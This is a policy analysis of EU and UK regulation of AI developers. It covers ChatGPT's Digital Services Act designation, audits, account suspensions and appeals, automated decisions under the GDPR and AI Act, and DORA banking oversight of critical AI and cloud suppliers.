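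The Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU and how well a company reduces them. An approved team could ask OpenAI for data on how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice about medicines, which outsiders can now only estimate by sending it their own questions. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, can collect public data, but this is less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying a social network because most ChatGPT conversations are private.

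Access has developed slowly. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using the approved route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

**Advertising.** OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations in which they want to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the public ad archive to include these hints, so that people can see whether a company asked to appear beside discussions of an illness, for example. OpenAI could object that the Act requires it to disclose only how ads target groups of people, whereas the hints describe conversations. The Commission has promised guidelines on ad archives (European Board for Digital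 Services, 2026), which could settle the question.

### Search, chat, memory and agents

Most people know ChatGPT as a chatbot, and a conversation need not involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the DSA's duties clearly apply to search and could reach further. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and they argue that chat could count as one. Even if it does not, they say, OpenAI would have to examine how the underlying model works, because the model's training data and how it chooses and cites sources affect search results. The Commission has left open the possibility that the duties reach beyond search by announcing that it can investigate "any related system" where applicable.

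Stan reads the designation more narrowly, as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational functions. Earlier decisions give this view some support. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service, and WhatsApp for its broadcasting feature, Channels.

But private messages on WhatsApp are largely separate from its Channels, whereas ChatGPT combines search and chat in the same conversation, and the model determines when to search. Suppose a patient asks whether she can safely take two medicines together, and ChatGPT gives a wrong answer. The duties apply if it searched for the answer, but on the narrow reading they might not if it relied only on what it learned in training. The patient may not notice the difference. The narrow reading would also give OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT search less often, even though search was meant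 to make its answers more reliable.

The broader reading therefore makes more sense in practice, but the Commission's plans suggest that the existing law may not be enough. On 17 September it proposed the KIDS Act, which would require companies to avoid designs likely to make children emotionally dependent on AI companions. The proposal expressly includes "general conversational chatbots" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). That would cover conversation directly, but this duty would protect only children.

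| Part of the service | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Answers based on a web search | Yes |
| Conversation without a search | Disputed |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Probably, where it affects search answers |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Yes |
| Agents that act for the user | Unclear |
| Other companies' products built on the same model | Not because of this designation |

Very large search engines must offer users the option of recommendations without profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that using memories from past conversations is profiling, and that letting people switch memory off could satisfy the rule. But even with memory off, a user can reveal her job, health and politics in a single conversation, and ChatGPT will use those details in its later answers there. It is not clear whether a version without profiling would have to ignore them.

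Agents may cause harm after the search. An agent that compares flights is searching the web, but if it then buys the wrong ticket, the user loses money because of the purchase. OpenAI could argue that a search engine's duties end before the purchase.

The designation also gives little direct help to people who use OpenAI's models through another company. Patients using a clinic's chatbot that runs on the same model as ChatGPT would benefit if OpenAI fixed the model itself, but not if it only added a filter to ChatGPT.

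### What earlier audits found

The yearly audit covers the company's compliance with the Act. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the rule that the auditor must give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company chooses its own auditor, so these audits have the same weakness as the private arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

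*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from 2024. It looked at how auditors checked compliance with the rules on recommendations, advertising to children and the use of sensitive data in advertising. It found that the auditors used inconsistent methods and that their work lacked technical depth.

Part of the problem was that the auditors used techniques from financial auditing. They read documents, interviewed managers, inspected samples of code or settings, and checked that the company's controls worked at the time. A control on a company's accounts usually keeps working until somebody changes it, but a recommendation system or chatbot can behave differently for each user and from one day to the next.

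Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok that shows such an audit can miss false explanations. TikTok tells users why it has recommended a video. It gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provided explanations could have approved the system.

They recommend that auditors create simulated users and record what the service shows them. This would suit ChatGPT well. An auditor could pose as a 14-year-old who wants to lose weight quickly, repeat the conversation a thousand times and count the dangerous answers. The auditor could repeat the test after each major update, though OpenAI must not be able to recognise the test accounts.

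The 2026 reports show that an auditor can be tough on the company that hired it. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), FTI Consulting gave Pornhub a negative opinion for the second year in a row, finding that it was failing to protect children. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites.

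Most companies now assess their protection of children against guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, and Google now also assesses the risks of people using AI to think about suicide or forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The Commission and public concern probably prompted these changes more than auditors did. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the reports do not show whether users are safe.

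Fines have put more pressure on companies. By September 2026 the Commission had fined X €120 million, the shopping site Temu €200 million and its rival AliExpress €550 million. It fined Temu in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products, almost 19 months after opening the investigation in October 2024. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for less time than that, so OpenAI could introduce and replace a harmful model before the Commission reached a decision.

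In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix some of the violations, and an independent auditor must check that Temu carries it out, according to Fakti.bg's *EC* (2026). This is a more promising use of audits because the auditor has a specific repair to check and the Commission will decide whether it has worked. The Commission has since preliminarily found that Temu's protections against illegal products are also inadequate, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026).

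### Two laws for one company

OpenAI must also follow the AI Act, and Mondaq warns that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other.

| | AI Act, largest models | Digital Services Act, largest services |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Computing power used in training | 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| What the duties cover | The model | ChatGPT's search function, and perhaps more |
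| Main risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation | Illegal content and harm to children, health, rights, elections and public security |
| Outside checks | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, under the Code of Practice | No comparable deadlines |
| What the public gets | At most a summary of the model report | Risk assessments and audit reports |
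| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | 6% of turnover |

Suppose OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT that is better at hacking and more likely to flatter people. It would report on the hacking risk to the AI Office under the AI Act, and assess how the flattery could affect users' mental health under the Digital Services Act. Large-scale manipulation could fall under both laws, and OpenAI could use many of the same tests for each. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to limit this duplication. A company that builds a model into a very large search engine and manages the model's risks under the Digital Services Act is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks remain that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacking and loss of control would be obvious candidates for that exception.

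The two laws together still leave gaps. Before the designation, Kaun (2026) complained in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* that chatbots fell between one law that regulated models and another that regulated platforms. This is now less true of ChatGPT, but a chatbot with 40 million users would still avoid the yearly audit. Neither law generally requires a developer to warn users before changing or retiring a model.

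Extra paperwork is a fair concern. Verfassungsblog cites an estimate by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, that complying with the Digital Services Act costs a single large platform €260 million a year. For ChatGPT, that would be about €1.63 for each monthly search user in the EU. OpenAI can probably afford it, and smaller rivals fall below the user threshold, but the money is well spent only if the audits find problems that OpenAI would otherwise miss or ignore.

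On 4 December the Commission began collecting views for an evaluation of the Act, including which services it covers and how it fits with other EU laws. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission aims to finish by November 2027, probably before anyone outside OpenAI and the regulators has read an audit of ChatGPT.

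## Suspended accounts and automated decisions: who can appeal, and to whom

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people take a dispute to an outside body when Facebook or TikTok closes their account. Most ChatGPT users probably don't have that right, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a platform.

Businesses can also lose access to a developer's API, which can disable a product their own customers use. An employer, bank or benefits office may reject someone partly because of a model's answer, even if that person has never used the model. Users and businesses have to appeal to the developer, whereas a rejected applicant's claim is mainly against the organisation that turned them down.

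### A user and a business lose access

On 5 June 2026 a fault at OpenAI locked an unknown number of people out of ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted it had "incorrectly suspended" some accounts and restored them in under three hours, according to the timeline in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026).

*Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026) describes a suspension from the same week, which OpenAI did not reverse. Madbaron appealed immediately and got an automatic reply upholding the decision. Madbaron writes that OpenAI later restored the accounts of people who had simply waited, but that support staff said they could not reopen an appeal after a final decision. An OpenAI representative replied on the company's forum that OpenAI had banned Madbaron's account a day before the fault and that a specialist team had reviewed the case by hand.

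Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which version is right. But if a fault causes a wave of suspensions, the company should reopen every appeal it rejected during that period, without waiting for users to ask.

More complaints followed in November. The Russian-language article *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) describes a subscriber of about four years who said that OpenAI had rejected two appeals automatically, one in about a minute. Some users blamed their VPNs, which make a connection seem to come from another country, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Мінфін's *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026) cautions that there is no evidence of a mass campaign of bans.

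*API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* describes a case typical of businesses' complaints on OpenAI's forum. A software developer in Kazakhstan had built OpenAI's models into several services. On 30 March 2026 OpenAI deactivated the developer's API organisation, the account those services used to access the models. It rejected an appeal within a day and said it would consider no further appeals. The developer says OpenAI never named the rule it thought the organisation had broken.

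This is only one side's version, and OpenAI may have had a good reason. But people who used those services would have lost them too, and had no account of their own to appeal about.

### How the companies handle appeals

OpenAI may deactivate an account if the user breaks its usage policies, improperly shares an account or API key, or fails to verify their identity or age. It may also temporarily suspend an account that it suspects has been hacked. Users can appeal through a link in the notification email or a web form. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that OpenAI "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" its decision, but OpenAI does promise to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds.

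Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* tells banned users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. They can also export their data there, though Anthropic may limit what they can take, depending on the violation. This protection is valuable because several of the ChatGPT users who complained in November said they had lost their saved conversations along with their accounts. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, members can request a review. API customers get warnings based on violations across their entire account, so a business may be able to find which of its own customers is responsible before it loses access.

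Google's procedure depends on the product. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* explains that Gemini users should follow the instructions in the notice they receive, while some developer tools have their own forms. Some restrictions affect the person's entire Google account, which could include their email and files. One user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, wrote in *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026) that Google had promised to reactivate the account within 24 to 72 hours of an appeal, but it was still inactive more than 90 hours later.

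All three companies review their own decisions, and Kiến Thức found no common deadline for these reviews. A few days' delay may only annoy someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, but a small software company could lose its customers because of it.

### How many suspensions are mistakes?

Anthropic publishes figures every six months. *Platform Security* (2025) gave the first set, for the second half of 2024. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) continued the series, with updates in January and July 2026.

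| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of successful appeals tripled. Anthropic may have started banning people more carelessly, or its reviewers may have become more generous. A single faulty filter could also have caused thousands of bans that the company later reversed.

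Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in the latest period, so the figures do not show how many bans were wrong. Assuming Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, 42,000 bans were wrong if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and about 1.2 million were wrong if mistakes were as common among people who didn't appeal as among those who did. The true number is probably much closer to the lower figure, since spammers with hundreds of disposable accounts have little reason to appeal. But some people with a good case also give up or never see the appeal form.

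Anthropic does not break down the totals by the rule broken, the country, or whether the user was paying. The figures also leave out how long reviews took and whether a person did them. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that cites the figures for late 2025, warns that a whole company can lose access to Claude. The totals do not show how often this happens, and one ban may affect a single hobbyist or a firm with 500 staff.

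OpenAI publishes less. Its main page of figures, *Trust & transparency*, gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but not for bans, appeals or reversals. The company files separate data on its European services under the Digital Services Act, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that it counts warnings as suspensions of service, so the suspension figures overstate how many people lost access. Google does not appear to publish figures for Gemini.

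Suppose, as a rough example, that OpenAI suspends 0.1% of its 1.2 billion users in a year, and 5% of those suspensions are mistakes. It would suspend 1.2 million people, 60,000 of them wrongly. If half of those 60,000 appealed and reviewers corrected 80% of the mistakes they saw, 24,000 people would get their accounts back and 36,000 would not. OpenAI could truthfully report that it had reversed only 2% of suspensions, although 5% had been wrong.

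An outside auditor could get a better estimate by fully reviewing a random sample of 1,000 suspensions, whether or not the users had appealed. If 5% of all suspensions were wrong, the auditor's estimate would usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of that figure.

### Three steps under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act sets out three steps for challenging a suspension, and the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* reproduces them in full. The steps apply to different kinds of service. A hosting service stores information for its users, and an online platform, such as Facebook, is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public.

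| Step | What the user gets | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons (Article 17) | The facts, the rule broken, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision | Hosting services, including platforms |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | A free review, available for at least six months, that the company cannot leave entirely to software | Online platforms |
| Outside dispute body (Article 21) | An independent decision, normally within 90 days, which the company can reject | Online platforms |

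None of these steps applies to a service simply because it is a search engine. ChatGPT's designation doesn't change this, and Vermeulen and Lemoine do not list a right of appeal among the designation's consequences.

Search engines do have some weaker duties that help users. They must describe their complaint procedure in their terms and apply content restrictions objectively, proportionately and with regard to users' rights. The largest must also provide a short summary of their terms, including the available remedies. Every search engine must give users a way to contact it that does not rely solely on automated tools. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI names an AI chat window as its contact point for EU users and adds a phone number with a North American freephone prefix. Whether this is enough depends on whether someone in Europe can reach a person through either.

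But ChatGPT is more than a search engine, so other parts of it may fall under the stronger rules. Like Verfassungsblog, *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) classifies ChatGPT as a hosting service, and it classifies all search engines the same way. If courts agreed, OpenAI would have to give reasons under Article 17. The paper also describes custom GPTs, which users can share, as the part of ChatGPT most like a platform.

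OpenAI already accepts some of this. Its 2025 report under the Act covers ChatGPT, search, the public catalogue of GPTs and the developer forum, and in it OpenAI states that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. If OpenAI removes a user's custom GPT from the public catalogue, that user therefore has a good claim to all three steps. A user banned over a private conversation has a much weaker claim to an outside review, because the conversation was never public. Anthropic likewise holds, in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), that only some parts of the Claude app come under the Act.

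The three steps also apply only when a company acts because of information the user provided. They clearly cover a ban for posting threats, but may not cover one for sharing a password, failing an identity check or connecting from the wrong country, which are among the reasons OpenAI and Anthropic give for closing accounts. Businesses that use only the API have even less protection under the Act, because the API is neither a search engine nor a public platform.

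### What outside dispute bodies have achieved

Outside appeals against social networks' decisions have existed long enough to produce some evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other services, free for users. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when it made more than 10,200 decisions, taking an average of 65 days each. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could examine the content.

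That figure is a poor guide to suspensions, because most of the cases it covers were about posts that somebody wanted removed. For suspended accounts, the centre disagreed with the platform in only 35% of cases, and it could examine fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 that qualified. In most of the others, the platform did not send the content that led to the ban.

When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default, as it did in 72% of all its decisions. Nobody has examined the case in a default decision, and the platform does not have to restore the account. The centre says it still doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms follow its decisions.

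Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of reports from the largest platforms, found that outside bodies decided against the platform in 85.5% of 7,770 cases in the second half of 2025. Default decisions may also explain much of this figure. At Appeals Centre Europe, the equivalent figure over its reporting year was 88%, but it falls to 59% without the defaults.

Far more people get decisions reversed through internal complaints. Maynard found that platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they reported an outcome. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, so it depends heavily on what the company moderates and how. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports a European Commission figure of about 30% for the Act's first two years. Both overall rates are much higher than Anthropic's 11%,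 but most of the complaints concern posts or products rather than banned accounts, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's reviews are too strict.

If lawmakers extended outside review to chatbots, they would first need to deal with missing evidence. A suspended ChatGPT user may have lost the conversation that led to the ban, leaving OpenAI with the only copy. The dispute body would need the power to demand that copy, with the user's consent. If OpenAI still did not hand it over, the company should have to restore the account, unless that would put someone in danger.

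### When an employer or bank relies on a model

Derek Mobley, an American job seeker, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used hiring software from Workday, and that every one rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that employers control their own hiring. Workday's software is specialised for hiring, but an applicant whose CV an employer put through a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT would have the same difficulty finding out who was responsible.

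Mobley sued the supplier, but in the EU the main claims are against the deployer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees. If the company relies on a contract or on agreement, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

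The word "solely" used to leave a large gap, because a credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score, while the bank could argue that its own staff made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

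Suppose a recruiter asks a model to rank 500 CVs and reads only the top 20. The other 480 applicants can argue that the ranking was the decision, because no person looked at their CVs. If the recruiter reads all 500 and treats the ranking as a minor factor, Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply. An applicant can't tell from the outside which of these happened.

A company that sells employers ready-made scores of applicants looks a lot like SCHUFA, so an applicant might have a claim against it as well. The developer of a general-purpose model is further removed if the employer writes the scoring instructions and sends the CVs through the API. Under the GDPR, the employer is then normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the developer is a "processor" working on its behalf. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using output about a person to make hiring decisions,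 but an applicant who has no contract with OpenAI would struggle to enforce that rule.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to have the deployer of an AI system explain clearly how the system contributed to a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply even when a human made the final decision.

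It is unclear when the right to an explanation starts to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Read literally, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer could argue that nobody can use it until December 2027, because the postponed sections contain the rule on which systems count as high-risk. Applicants would be unwise to count on it sooner. The deployer's duty to tell people that it uses such a system also starts only then, and someone who doesn't know that a model was involved is unlikely to ask for an explanation.

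**What the developer has to supply.** A deployer can show an applicant the instructions and CV it gave the model, and the model's answer, but it cannot easily explain why the model gave that answer. Asking the model isn't enough, because its explanation may not match what produced the result.

Repeating the request many times, with and without one detail, gives better evidence. The employer could run the rejected CV 100 times as it was, and 100 times with its two-year career gap removed. If the model recommended an interview 30 times in the first set and 70 times in the second, the gap mattered. The first set would also show that the outcome was partly luck, since the same CV sometimes passed.

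This test works only if the employer can still use the same snapshot with the same settings and knows whether a filter or another model handled the original request. The developer controls all of this. The GDPR requires a processor to help the controller answer people's requests as far as possible, which gives the employer a basis for asking the developer for help, but it does not explicitly require the developer to keep an old model running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws most API models, so an applicant who complains seven months after a decision could find that nobody can repeat it. Employers should run such tests before the developer withdraws a snapshot and keep the results.

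### Abuse, cost and secrecy

Scammers can appeal as easily as honest users, and a criminal group could send thousands of appeals to swamp the reviewers. The company can keep an account closed until it decides the appeal, so appealing need not give scammers access in the meantime. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to warn people who often submit clearly unfounded complaints, then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable time. The Council of the EU (2022) text requires platforms to judge each case on its facts, including how many unfounded complaints the person has made.

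Companies could overuse this power, though. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. YouTube also had one of the lowest reversal rates. Its users may send more hopeless complaints, but outsiders can't rule out that YouTube dismisses complaints too quickly.

The largest developers could afford human review. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months. Spending 15 minutes on each would take about 100,000 hours, or roughly 125 people working 800 hours each, and would cost about $5 million at $50 an hour. Complicated cases would take longer, but software could settle the easy ones in the user's favour and leave people to check the rejections. Small developers would struggle more, which is why the Digital Services Act exempts most small platforms from its complaint rules.

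A more serious objection is that a fraudster who learns exactly what gave him away will avoid it next time. But a company can say which rule it thinks a user broke, and roughly when, without revealing how it found out. For example, it could write that several people seemed to be sharing the account in early March. An honest user could then explain that she had been travelling.

Kiến Thức describes a case where even naming the rule did not give the user enough information to contest the decision. In October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j said that OpenAI had closed their account for "Cyber Abuse". OpenAI had not said what activity it objected to, so log4j had to guess which accusation to answer. The researcher had published posts about taking control of a Samsung television to find out what data it collected, but denied using OpenAI's services to find or exploit the television's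 flaws.

An independent reviewer could see the evidence in confidence and decide whether it supported the ban. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in a February 2025 case about an Austrian woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data. If the company claimed that part of the explanation was a trade secret, it had to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

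## Banking rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK can oversee a technology company directly if many banks rely on it and could not easily replace it. Bank supervisors consider what would stop working if a supplier failed, whereas the AI Act's criteria are based mainly on the computing power used to train a model, and the Digital Services Act's on the number of users. Bank supervisors already oversee cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

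### How a supplier becomes critical

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms. It requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for digital services and to mark those that support a "critical or important function". A function is critical or important if disrupting it would seriously damage the firm's finances or services, or if doing it badly would stop the firm complying with financial law.

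The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, use these registers to decide jointly which suppliers are critical. They must consider:

- how badly a large failure would disrupt financial services, given the number of client firms and their total assets
- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far the firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
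- how hard it would be to replace the supplier, given the alternatives and the cost, time and risk of moving.

The supplier has six weeks to respond to their assessment. A company that is not on the list can also ask to join it.

The registers are much better evidence of dependence than a count of accounts, because they show what each firm uses a service for. Counting subcontractors should also help identify models that banks use only through another company's software, which the AI Act's count of business users could miss. But a bank may not know that its fraud-detection supplier has started using a general-purpose model, and then it can't record that use in its register.

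In November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom (PwC Legal, *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*).

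In the UK, ministers decide which suppliers are "critical third parties". HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named the first four in July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* sets out the legal test. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* says these suppliers must follow six fundamental rules.

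| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three supervisory authorities, jointly | The Treasury, after consulting the supplier and the regulators |
| Test | The four criteria above | Whether a failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it |
| Who oversees the supplier | One of the three authorities takes the lead | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority |
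| Standards for the supplier | Recommendations, which it can reject if it gives reasons | Rules that regulators can enforce |
| Designated so far | 19 companies | 4 companies |

### What the overseers can do

Under DORA, the lead overseer can demand documents, call in the supplier's representatives for questioning, enter its premises and seal its records. The supplier pays fees that cover the full cost of this oversight but does not choose who examines it, which avoids a weakness of the private audits at OpenAI and Anthropic.

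If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would pay up to about €550,000 a day, or roughly €100 million over six months. The 1% cap is a fifth of the daily rate the AI Office can charge for the products it supervises.

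The overseer cannot use these penalties to force a supplier to follow a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicly name the supplier if the explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. Such an order is less drastic than a recall under the AI Act, because customers outside finance keep the service and banks must already have a plan for leaving. Supervisors must also give the banks enough time to carry out that plan.

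Overseers have limited power to inspect suppliers based outside the EU. Such a supplier must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated if banks are to keep using it. But the overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the company agrees and the country's authorities don't object. If the people who train and update a model all work in California, inspecting the EU subsidiary may reveal little about their work.

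### Which AI models are covered?

Neither list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, but that may change soon. *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (CNA, 2 December 2026) reports that Marc Andries, who directs the EU's joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to be on the list "sooner rather than later", but neither official gave a date.

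The companies' interest makes sense because banks have to check their suppliers anyway, and a developer that already answers to a financial supervisor may find it easier to sell to them. Banks should be careful about treating designation as an endorsement, though, since it means that a supplier is important, not that it is reliable.

For now, oversight depends on how a bank buys its model. Google Cloud is on both lists, so overseers can probably examine how it supplies Gemini to banks that use the model for critical work. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, overseers could inspect how Amazon runs the service and ask Amazon about its subcontractors, but they would have no direct power over Anthropic, which trains the model. If the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, nobody oversees Anthropic under DORA.

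The difference between these routes can matter. During the server faults of August 2025, Anthropic's own service misdirected a far larger share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests than Amazon's platform did. EU overseers today would have power only over Amazon's platform, the route that worked better. Their oversight cannot explain the gap, because the first designations came three months after the faults.

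The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted faster progress and said in January 2026 that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July list included the cloud providers but not the specialist AI developers.

On 31 July 2026, the EU authorities published a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement put no new legal duties on developers, but that banks will expect more from them on security, governance and subcontracting. A large bank can insist on stricter terms, while a small insurer may have to accept what the developer offers.

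### The ChatGPT outage of June 2025

On 10 June 2025, at 8:36 a.m. Paris time, a routine operating system update began disconnecting many of OpenAI's servers from the network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. The worst period ran from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Paris, or 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. in California.

OpenAI's engineers received alerts immediately, but they had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly, so they had to reinstall the system software on many of them. The API recovered fully after about 13 hours and ChatGPT after more than 15. OpenAI has since switched off automatic daily updates on these servers, and it said it was planning regular recovery drills.

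A partial outage is easier to survive than a total one. If a quarter of requests fail at random, software that tries each request up to three times will get answers to about 98% of them (1 − 0.25³). In practice, failures tend to cluster, and thousands of customers retrying at once can slow the recovery.

Customers bore most of the cost. In South Korea, OpenAI gave paying subscribers a credit, which The Asia Business Daily put at about 6.4% of the monthly fee, or $1.28 on a $20 plan. An OpenAI representative told the newspaper that, as far as they knew, only Korean subscribers were getting it. OpenAI's *June 10th Service Disruption FAQ* said that Korean API customers would get no refund, because OpenAI had not charged them for the service they could not use, and that OpenAI was not liable for special damages. A firm that paid staff overtime to do the model's work would have had to bear that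 cost itself.

An outage can also affect the app but not the API. On 2 March 2026 Claude went down for 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the problem came back later that day. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude ‘Operational’ After International Outage* quotes Anthropic's status page, where the company said that the fault was in the Claude app and its login system and that the API was working. Bank employees who typed questions into the app would have lost access, while a bank's own software could have kept working through the API.

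Oversight does not prevent all supplier outages. CNA reports that a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and that a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. The EU had designated both companies as critical suppliers about a year earlier. Nobody knows how many outages the oversight has prevented, but banks still need their own plans for when a supplier fails.

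### A bank that uses a model to sort disputed payments

Suppose a bank in the EU receives 2,000 card payment disputes a day. A general-purpose model approves or rejects refunds for 1,400 of them and passes the other 600 to staff, who can handle at most 800 a day. The bank treats this work as a critical or important function because errors could put it in breach of payments law.

The bank must tell its supervisor about the planned contract and test the system at least once a year. The contract must set measurable performance targets and require the developer to warn the bank of anything that might materially affect its ability to meet them. It must also let the bank and its supervisor inspect the developer, though they can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement, which offered a yearly auditor's report on security,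 would fall well short of these requirements, so the bank would have to negotiate extra terms.

Some banks, which supervisors choose for their importance and risk, must also hire testers at least every three years to attack their live systems as real hackers would. The developer must take part if the test covers its service. Several banks can share one test of the same supplier, so the supplier doesn't have to deal with a separate team for each customer.

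The bank must also write, test and review an exit plan. The plan must show how the bank would move the work to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period. OpenAI gives six months' notice before retiring most API models, which might be long enough for that transition.

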